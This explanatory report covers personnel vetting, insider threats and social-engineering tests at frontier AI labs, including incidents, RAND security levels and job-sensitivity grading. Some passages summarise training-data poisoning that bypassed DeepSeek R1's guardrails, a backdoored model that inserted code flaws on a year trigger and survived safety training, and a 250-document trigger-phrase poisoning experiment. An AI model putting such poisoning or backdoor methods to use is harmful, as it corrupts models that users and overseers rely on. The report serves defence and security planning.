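# Vetting and Social-Engineering Tests for Staff at Frontier AI Companies

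## What is being protected, from whom, and by what means

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Some of their employees and contractors can copy a finished model, alter the training data for the next one, or explain to an outsider how the company trains its models. Vetting and social-engineering tests deal with these people rather than the computers they use. Vetting means collecting information about a person and deciding whether to trust them with a particular kind of access. In a social-engineering test, testers working for the company try to get access or information from staff by deceiving or pressuring them, as a real attacker would, and record who complies and who reports the attempt.

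### Three assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND put the cost of running a copy at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), give developers a reason to deploy their models safely.

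Weights are nevertheless the easiest of the three assets to guard. They fill terabytes, so a security team has a fair chance of noticing someone copying them out, and a company can keep them on a limited set of servers. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, because software can let them use the weights without copying them. That leaves a fairly short list of weight custodians, the people whose jobs give direct access to the raw weights, few enough that the company can vet each one very closely.

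Tampering with training data is a greater danger than unauthorised reading of it. Labs scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from suppliers, so secrecy protects only part of it. But anyone who can change the data can alter the model, because the model learns from whatever the data contain. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator carried out a small subversion from outside by putting malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for training. Users could then get past the safety guardrails of DeepSeek's R1 model.

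An insider with write access could poison training data directly, without planting it in public and hoping that the company collects it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, makes this point about insider access for both poisoned training sets and stolen weights. It also cites an intern's alleged sabotage of a training run, which suggests that seniority is a poor guide to who could do damage. The damage may also be hard to repair. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A lab therefore needs to know who can change its training data, including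 contractors, and whether a second person checks each change.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of know-how that makes models better or cheaper to train. According to the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a rival who has all of these, it may be worth more than any one set of weights, because it improves every later model.

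Insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are small. Participants in the RAND researchers' workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Everyone who was in the right meeting knows such an idea, and still knows it after they resign. Protecting insights therefore requires care with far more staff than protecting weights does, including care over what they learn. The RAND researchers' main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it.

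### Four kinds of insider

In this report, an insider is anyone with authorised access, whether employee or contractor, who causes harm through it deliberately, under pressure or by mistake. Some official definitions are broader than others. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers everyone who has or once had authorised access or inside knowledge, including vendors and repair workers, whether or not they cause harm. In Britain, CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* limited the term to people who exploit their access for unauthorised purposes, or intend to. This excluded honest employees who were tricked, although CPNI did offer advice on inadvertent breaches. NPSA, which took over CPNI's work, has used a definition close to CISA's since May 2023.

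Sorting insiders by how an outsider gains use of their access helps in choosing countermeasures. One type is the planted candidate, who works for the outsider before joining. RAND describes adversaries who train people in advance and help them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs. This is slow and expensive, but many employers hire on similar criteria, so a state that does it at scale can use agents it trained long before it chose the target.

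The recruited employee joins in good faith and later agrees to help an adversary for money, out of resentment or for a cause. RAND points out that an adversary can pose as anyone and fit the story to the listener, for example by appealing for transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or by offering a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. Some recruits may not recognize a bribe if it is presented as a fee for trying out a new product.

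A coerced employee acts under threat. Adversaries often create the grounds for the threat themselves. They persuade someone to copy one harmless-looking file, then explain that this was a serious offence and threaten to expose the person unless he or she keeps helping. Adversaries can also threaten an employee's relatives.

A deceived employee never agrees to anything improper. They might give a login code to a caller claiming to be from the IT department, or answer a stranger's friendly technical questions at a conference. Intelligence officers call the second tactic elicitation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to it because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

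These four leave out the many employees who steal on their own initiative. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counted 157 insiders recruited or induced by outsiders, 14.0 per cent of its cases. The true share may be higher, because a well-run recruitment is harder to discover than a lone theft, but it would have to be several times higher for outside recruiters to account for most cases. For vetting purposes, lone thieves resemble recruited employees and may show similar warning signs, such as grievances, money trouble and plans to start a rival firm.

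Vetting mainly addresses insiders who were planted, recruited or coerced. A false identity, an undisclosed tie to a foreign government, a large debt or a relative within a hostile state's reach may show up in records or an interview. CPNI notes that an insider may join with bad intentions or be triggered to act during employment, but a check at hiring can find only what exists by then. Continuous vetting, in which automated record checks go on for as long as a person holds access, partly makes up for this.

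Vetting does little to prevent deception. A loyal, solvent and truthful engineer can still believe a convincing caller, and nothing in the engineer's file will predict it. A company can try the trick itself and see whether people fall for it, whether they report it, and whether its procedures stop the attempt when someone is fooled. NPSA's *insider risk mitigation digital learning* warns that accidents can do as much damage as deliberate acts and that different types of insider call for different strategies.

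The division is rough, because a test can also examine how staff respond to attempts to recruit them. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes an experiment in which psychologists at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The messages purported to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. There were three messages, modelled on ones that real adversaries had used, and each went further than the last. The psychologists then sought interviews with employees who had reported the messages and with those who had not.

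### Grades of attacker and levels of security

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND's 2024 report grades attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, each the protection needed to stop attackers at the matching grade.

| Attacker | Typical case | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to thwart them |
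| OC2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to thwart most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3: likely to thwart them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4: likely to thwart most |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly thwart most |

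These levels describe attackers and defences. A separate scheme of five sensitivity levels, which comes up later, grades jobs.

RAND puts the insider in the middle of the table, beside the crime syndicate, because a robust defence costs about as much in either case. This category covers only insiders acting without a state's help, who have little money but a great deal of access. An employee planted or recruited by a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with OC4 or OC5 resources, and the SL3 measures are not designed for that threat.

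Personnel measures become stricter at higher levels. In the 2026 version for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put security training and structured exit procedures at level 2, and new-hire screening and monitoring of behaviour on company systems at level 3. Level 4 adds strict travel policies and a duty to report relationships. The researchers ask for staff with a government clearance or an equivalent check only at level 5, and they consider even that an imperfect defence against a planted operative. A lab might use different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

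### How feasible the human routes are

In its 2024 report, RAND also scored how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed by each of 38 routes. A score of 1 means that a single operation against an average technology company with basic security has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. Four of the routes correspond closely to the four kinds of insider.

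| Kind of insider (RAND's name for the route) | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted (candidate placement) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Recruited (bribes and cooperation) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Coerced (extortion) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Deceived (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An amateur has the means to deceive staff, while planting a job candidate takes a state. RAND's figures are less certain than they look, because they are rounded central estimates from the opinions of 32 interviewees, two of whom were insider-threat specialists. Views varied widely on bribery, extortion and candidate placement, but relatively little on social engineering, which RAND groups with the theft of credentials. An attack also counts as successful if it gains one useful step towards the weights, even if the attacker is still far from obtaining them. The interviewees broadly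 agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

Two years later Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method from weights to insights. They list 44 routes, 38 inherited from the weights report and six new. Two of the new ones, elicitation and the risk from former employees, work entirely through people. Three more are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Most of the six would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights but sufficient for stealing an idea that fits in a few sentences.

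Twenty experts took part in that study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They rated human-intelligence routes, which target people, as highly feasible for every level of attacker from OC1 to OC5, and the workshop participants consistently named these routes the highest-priority threat. This appears to contradict the 2024 scores, in which amateurs had almost no chance of succeeding with bribes or planted candidates.

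Part of the difference probably comes from the target, since coaxing an idea out of someone is easier than getting them to copy a guarded file. Part may come from grouping routes together. The human routes that the researchers specifically name as open to even the weakest attackers are social engineering and former employees, not planted candidates or extortion. The scoring also differed. In 2026 each expert answered yes or no for each route, and the researchers pooled the answers into a five-point scale, so a high score may reflect agreement that a route is workable more than how likely it is to work. The safest reading is that any attacker can try to deceive a lab's staff or talk to former employees, while planted candidates remain a problem for labs that expect a state to target them.

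*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. It lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work as a priority area, but not among the ten rated most important. A lab that wants to act anyway would need to decide what vetting would involve, for which jobs and at what depth. It would also need to decide how to test whether its staff can be deceived, and how to judge the results.

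## How outsiders have reached AI companies through their staff

RAND's feasibility scores reflect what experts expect to happen, while the cases below are actual incidents that someone noticed and that a company, prosecutor or journalist then made public. An engineer who memorised an idea and sold it quietly would not appear among them. The cases can show that a route works, but they are a poor guide to how often people use it.

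### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On 9 October FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked for OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets.

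AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and who had planted it. Cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded Alfozan, the arrested employee, near the conference room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. The room had no camera, so the company installed one. According to the FBI, that camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television. Before his arrest, he also allegedly left a bag unattended in another room, containing a second recorder, his wallet and his identification.

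Much of the government's evidence concerns his use of AI tools. According to the complaint, he asked a staff productivity tool for building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. A later filing, described in a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November, alleges that he also used an internal tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The Financial Times, as retold in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, identified one such tool as Codex, OpenAI's AI agent. He allegedly asked it repeatedly about meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry, and requested internal context such as Slack messages. Before such tools existed, he would have had to ask colleagues,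 who might have wondered why he wanted to know. But the queries left a record, which prosecutors are now using.

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that a chatbot account associated with his spouse contained questions about building, installing and hiding recording equipment. Investigators linked that account to his through shared identifiers.

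Prosecutors also cite Alfozan's Saudi contacts in arguing that he was more than a prankster. They say he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* quotes an exchange from May 2026 in which the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan replied "100", a common way of agreeing. He said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. The Financial Times reported that he was also in touch with the Saudi communications minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco in September. CNBC described him as a venture partner in a Saudi venture-capital firm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused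 of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). None of this is illegal, and a prominent Saudi engineer in Silicon Valley might well have such contacts for innocent reasons.

The recordings are harder to explain away. Prosecutors say one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them made at OpenAI. They say the collection runs to more than 160 hours and includes at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. They date the OpenAI recordings to about three weeks in September. OpenAI concluded that the recorder it found had been placed there around 28 September, two days before it was discovered. If both are right, someone had been recording meetings there for weeks before anyone noticed.

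Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the only charge concerns a federal recording statute. The defence later described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse motive. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have left the motive open. Their October filing, reported in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, suggested that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. He therefore cannot be placed among the kinds of insider described earlier.

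The court first held Alfozan without bail, partly because he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he had a US naturalisation interview on 6 November. In November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse then ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, so the government may still bring more charges.

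On 25 November the government asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, but the defence has since said it will seek a delay.

### The Google engineer and his Chinese start-up

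Linwei Ding's case has gone further through the courts. Ding, a Chinese national who came to the United States as a student in 2010, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files about the chips, servers and software of Google's AI supercomputers to a personal Google Cloud account. The files would have helped a competitor build the machines used to train large models, but they did not contain the models themselves.

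Prosecutors said that about a month after the copying began, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the company as Rongshu and says that in 2023 he founded a second company, Zhisuan, which offered to build systems for training large models. One Zhisuan document advertised experience with Google's platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at work. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the copied material to his own computer.

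In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria, who will also preside over Alfozan's trial, threw out all seven espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the period charged, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Many later press reports still describe Ding as having stolen for China. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, and two years of supervised release. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade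 secret theft* that in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

On the evidence the judge accepted, Ding appears to have stolen the files on his own initiative to start a rival firm. The ruling also shows how hard it is to prove that an insider meant to help a state, even when the evidence includes the files, the start-up and an application to a Chinese government talent programme.

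The nearest proven case of a state using a technology company's employee is outside AI. In 2022 a US jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private data about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him, and Alfozan's prosecutors have cited that departure.

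### Workers hired under stolen identities

North Korea has reached companies through the hiring process. Its workers apply for remote jobs under the names of real Americans, and a helper in the United States keeps the company's laptop so that the worker appears to log in from there. In July 2025 a federal judge in Washington sentenced one such helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to more than eight years in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme had placed workers at more than 300 US companies. The main purpose was to earn wages for the North Korean government, but such jobs also give the workers access to company systems.

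In July 2024, KnowBe4, a US company that sells security training, reported that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team who was using a stolen identity. The company had held four video interviews, checked references and run a background check, which came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person. The applicant's photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the problem when the new employee's laptop began loading malware soon after it arrived. It said the worker had gained no access to its data.

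KnowBe4's experience is directly relevant to vetting at frontier labs, though it is not one itself. A background check covers the person named on the form, and the employer still has to confirm that the applicant is that person. AI also makes the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to prepare for interviews and then to do the work at US technology companies, which reduces the need to train them for years beforehand.

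### Phishing and break-ins

OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a group it suspected of being based in China, which researchers call SweetSpecter, had sent phishing emails to its employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with a fault and attached a file that would have installed spying software. OpenAI said it had blocked the emails to work accounts before they reached anyone's inbox. Such a request would not look strange to many staff at an AI company, because helping users is part of their job.

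In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including its main code repository. Reuters gave no details of how they took over the accounts, so it is unclear whether they deceived anyone. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

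Two other intrusions targeted messages between employees. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. The company said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. In late October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic and read Slack channels in which employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data more narrowly, saying it included some business contact information and a set of basic user account records. It is unclear from these accounts how much technical discussion Cathedral saw.

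### Files taken to rival firms

The most ordinary way for secrets to leave a company is with an employee who changes jobs. Apple has sued OpenAI and former Apple employees who joined it, alleging that they took trade secrets. OpenAI replied that Apple had failed to show that any confidential information was stolen (Reuters, in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim in a suit against an engineer who left for OpenAI.

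These are contested claims between competitors, and a company may sue partly to discourage its staff from leaving. Such losses are also hard to prevent through vetting, because the company that suffers them may have hired the person years earlier with no reason to doubt them. The new employer is better placed to act, because it can ask new staff to confirm that they have brought nothing from their previous employer. It also risks a lawsuit if they have.

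### What companies warn their staff about

In an October 2026 article carried by Mint, The Wall Street Journal described what OpenAI teaches its employees about such approaches. In one scenario, a spy who has brought a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an OpenAI employee who is also a parent, and asks about work during small talk. It is unclear from the article whether this happened or the trainers made it up. OpenAI also warns employees about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés, and seduction. To illustrate seduction, trainers tell of a spy service that sent a blond woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a red-haired woman and then a young man.

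The practical rules are more modest:

- Do not wear the company's logo outside the office.
- Use a privacy screen on public transport.
- Wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has compromised the cleaning or kitchen staff.

Only the last rule addresses contractors, who can read a diagram on a wall even if they have no account on any company system. OpenAI repeats the advice on Slack, and employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

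Nearly all of this training is about strangers. Alfozan, if the allegations are true, was a colleague with a valid badge for the building, and the training as reported includes little on what to do about a colleague who is somewhere he shouldn't be. The press accounts also give no sign that the companies have measured whether the training changes what staff do.

### Wide access inside OpenAI

The harm a dishonest or deceived employee can do depends on what they can access. In November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about this with management and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that leaders cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Several former employees said the discovery of the recorder had not surprised them.

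They complained mainly about the "monorepo", a single store that held most of the company's code. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The monorepo's size may once have protected it, since a thief would have had to know where to look, but AI agents can now search it quickly. The five also said the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the "sandboxes" in which researchers stress-test new models, even though employees often modified them.

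Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an earlier warning in a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the company was hacked that year.

OpenAI responded that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said that the monorepo excludes its model weights and some of its code, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that it now reviews internal tools regularly. A spokesperson cited the company's recent actions as evidence that its security programme works. According to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI reassigned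 a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August, and after Reuters asked for comment the company announced another internal "security sprint".

The two accounts are partly compatible, since the critics mostly describe past practice and the company mostly describes current practice. But Hacktron's researchers reached the monorepo as recently as July 2026. Ordinary engineers may well have no access to the weights, as OpenAI says, but the critics' account is more worrying when it comes to algorithmic insights.

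### Which measures might have caught these cases

Some people believe the known cases are a small fraction of the total. Randy Watt, whose firm does security assessments, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, is 90 per cent certain that spies have already infiltrated the big labs. Neither figure comes with an explanation of how it was reached, and nobody outside the labs could check either one.

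The last two columns of the table are judgements based on the public facts. "Check" means a company's checks before hiring, and "test" means a simulated attempt to deceive staff.

| Case | Route in | Could a check have shown it? | Could a test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 (trial pending) | Employee, allegedly with hidden recorders; unknown whether anyone directed him | Unknown. A records check probably not; questions about foreign contacts and business interests perhaps | Not his intentions. A dummy recorder could have shown whether staff would notice one |
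| Ding, Google, 2022–23 (convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing) | Employee copied files to a private account | Unlikely. The known dealings with Chinese firms began three years after Google hired him | No, though a test of badge use might have exposed the intern |
| KnowBe4, 2024 | Remote applicant with a stolen identity | The usual check failed; comparing the person with the identity document might have worked | Yes, if testers had posed as a false applicant |
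| Phishing of OpenAI staff, 2024 | Emails with a malicious file, posing as a user's request for help | No | Yes. This is what phishing tests imitate |
| Hacktron and OpenAI, 2026 | Researchers took over staff accounts; method unknown | No | Unknown |
| Cathedral and Anthropic, 2026 | Outsiders reached internal systems; method unknown | No sign that an employee helped | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Slack channels, 2023 | Outsider hacked in; method unknown | No sign that an employee helped | Unknown |
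| Apple's and xAI's claims (contested) | Departing employees allegedly took files | Unlikely, since the alleged taking came at the end of the job | No |

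## Sorting jobs by the harm their access allows

A company has to know what harm a job would let someone do before it can decide how closely to check that person. US government agencies choose the level of vetting for a position based on how much damage someone in it could cause, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a government leaflet on personnel vetting.

A private lab has good reasons to do the same. Deep checks are slow and intrusive, so there is little point in running them on people who process invoices. Grading the job before meeting the candidates also treats them alike. A manager who has already met them may want to skip a check for a star researcher, or order a deeper one for somebody with a foreign surname. Grading may also reveal access that a job never needed, which the company can remove without vetting anyone.

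### How US agencies grade a job

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), federal agencies must grade every job whose holder could do material harm to national security. There are three grades:

- **Noncritical-sensitive** jobs could cause significant or serious damage. They include jobs that need access to Secret or Confidential information.
- **Critical-sensitive** jobs could cause exceptionally grave damage. They include jobs that need Top Secret access.
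- **Special-sensitive** jobs could cause "inestimable" damage. They include jobs with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence material under extra controls.

A job that involves no classified information can fall in either of the two lower grades, and an agency head can place such a job in the top grade. The critical-sensitive grade covers people who could tamper with critical infrastructure undetected, and people with unlimited access to unclassified information whose disclosure would do exceptionally grave damage. A custodian of model weights would fit the second description if losing the weights would do that much damage. The grade also covers people who investigate staff or decide on their clearances.

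Several of these clauses depend on whether the jobholder could do the damage alone. Someone who needs a colleague's approval for every sensitive step is less dangerous, so an employer can sometimes lower a job's grade by changing how people do the work.

*Position Designation System* (2017), a manual from the Office of Personnel Management, gives agencies a four-step process for grading jobs, based on the job description and information from managers, personnel staff and security staff. An online tool automates the process. NBIS's *User Guide* to the tool explains that the level of investigation depends on both the job's national security duties and its "public trust" duties, which concern the integrity of government. DCSA's *Position Designation System (PDS) and Position Designation Tool (PDT)* warns that users who do not understand the options may make a wrong choice early on and end up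 with an inaccurate grade.

If an agency raises a job's grade and the job now needs a deeper investigation, the agency must start it within 14 working days and decide whether the current holder can keep doing the sensitive work in the meantime. In an emergency, the agency can appoint someone before the investigation is complete, but never to a special-sensitive job. OPM may also allow a lighter investigation for temporary jobs of up to 180 days. A lab should be wary of copying the rule for temporary jobs, given the intern who allegedly sabotaged a training run.

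None of this binds private companies, though agencies may extend it to contractors' jobs where the law allows. A lab that borrows the method has to decide for itself what counts as grave damage.

### The SL5 Task Force's five grades

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have a lab give every position a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the models that the lab has decided need protection at RAND's highest security level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs, government specialists and data-centre firms, issued the standard as a preliminary draft in March. It wants labs to be able to reach that security level by 2028 or 2029.

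SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 is for weight custodians. The standard leaves the grades in between to be defined in a companion document, but the agreements staff sign give some idea of them. People at SenL-1 and SenL-2 sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3 they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel and acknowledge dual authorisation, the rule that two people must approve certain actions. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights, so the other person could presumably be a SenL-4 engineer. Custodians accept special protocols and restrictions that continue after they leave.

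Higher-graded positions also require deeper vetting. The lab reviews each position's grade every year and whenever its duties change significantly. It re-screens SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13 months.

The strictest rules apply to "Red Zones", the hardened rooms where staff work with protected information. Only SenL-5 holders may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. All others, including SenL-4 engineers and vendors' technicians, need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the lab logs everything they do.

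This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that SenL-5 is a small group of custodians. Under the standard, any system with network access to protected information must be inside a Red Zone, and the protected network supports model development as well as weight storage. Many researchers would therefore work in Red Zones without needing access to the weights. Read literally, the standard requires a lab either to give those researchers the top grade or to have custodians accompany them all day.

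### RAND's measures beside the grades

RAND sets measures for staff at each of its security levels. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the measures for protecting insights are in addition to those for protecting model weights.

| Level | Personnel measures for weights | Personnel measures for insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic security training for new staff | None of its own |
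| 2 | Regular training for everyone; practice phishing attacks | Training in protecting sensitive work; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems | Screening of new hires; spot checks; automated monitoring of behaviour; a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment |
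| 4 | A reliability programme, like the US military's for staff who handle nuclear weapons, for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests | Reporting of relationships; strict travel rules; compulsory holidays and job rotation; review of publications |
| 5 | Protection for executives and people handling sensitive material; supervised access for everyone | Government clearance or an equivalent for specific insights; no remote work; living quarters on site |

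The compulsory holidays are there because irregularities tend to surface when the person who usually runs a system is away.

The schemes differ in how often they repeat the checks. RAND recommends screening every six months at level 3, which is for labs worried about criminals and lone insiders. The SL5 standard, written for labs that expect attacks from the most capable states, allows 13 months between checks on its custodians. It also requires continuous monitoring, which is most intensive for custodians and partly makes up for the longer interval. US agencies can leave up to five years between reinvestigations for sensitive jobs without classified access.

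RAND and the SL5 standard also differ on access for outsiders. RAND's level 4 policy never allows third parties access to the weights or the protected area around them, whereas the SL5 standard lets vendors into Red Zones under escort. RAND's rule is safer but harder to follow when, for example, a cooling unit fails and an outside technician may be needed to repair it.

The widest gap concerns people who know secrets but cannot reach the weights. Thiergart and colleagues include AI research among the assets to protect, but their criterion for grading a job mentions only models and critical infrastructure. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base clearance on which insights a person can see, even if that person has never handled a model file. A lab that used the SenL criterion alone could leave its best-informed researchers in a middle grade.

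RAND and the Task Force doubt that a company can do all of this without help. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest approximation of a government clearance that is feasible for a private company, but leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5.

### Jobs that are hard to place

#### People who can change training data

RAND's report on weights is about theft, so its levels offer little help with staff who could corrupt a model. Experiments on data poisoning suggest that these staff belong near the top. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), on data that included poisoned documents. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. About 250 poisoned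 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

So an attacker seems to need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset is. An engineer with write access could add 250 files in an afternoon. The experiment is a limited guide to frontier labs because the models were small by current standards and a subtler fault than producing gibberish might take more documents. Even so, an employee with write access could add far more than 250.

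Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the software flags. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Screening also does little to stop an employee from changing the data after it has been cleared. A job's grade should therefore depend on whether the person doing it can change the data alone. An engineer whose every change needs a colleague's approval can be placed one grade lower than an engineer who can make changes without approval, but the people who release flagged data, or who can switch off the approval rule, should stay in the higher grade.

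#### Researchers who hold no weights

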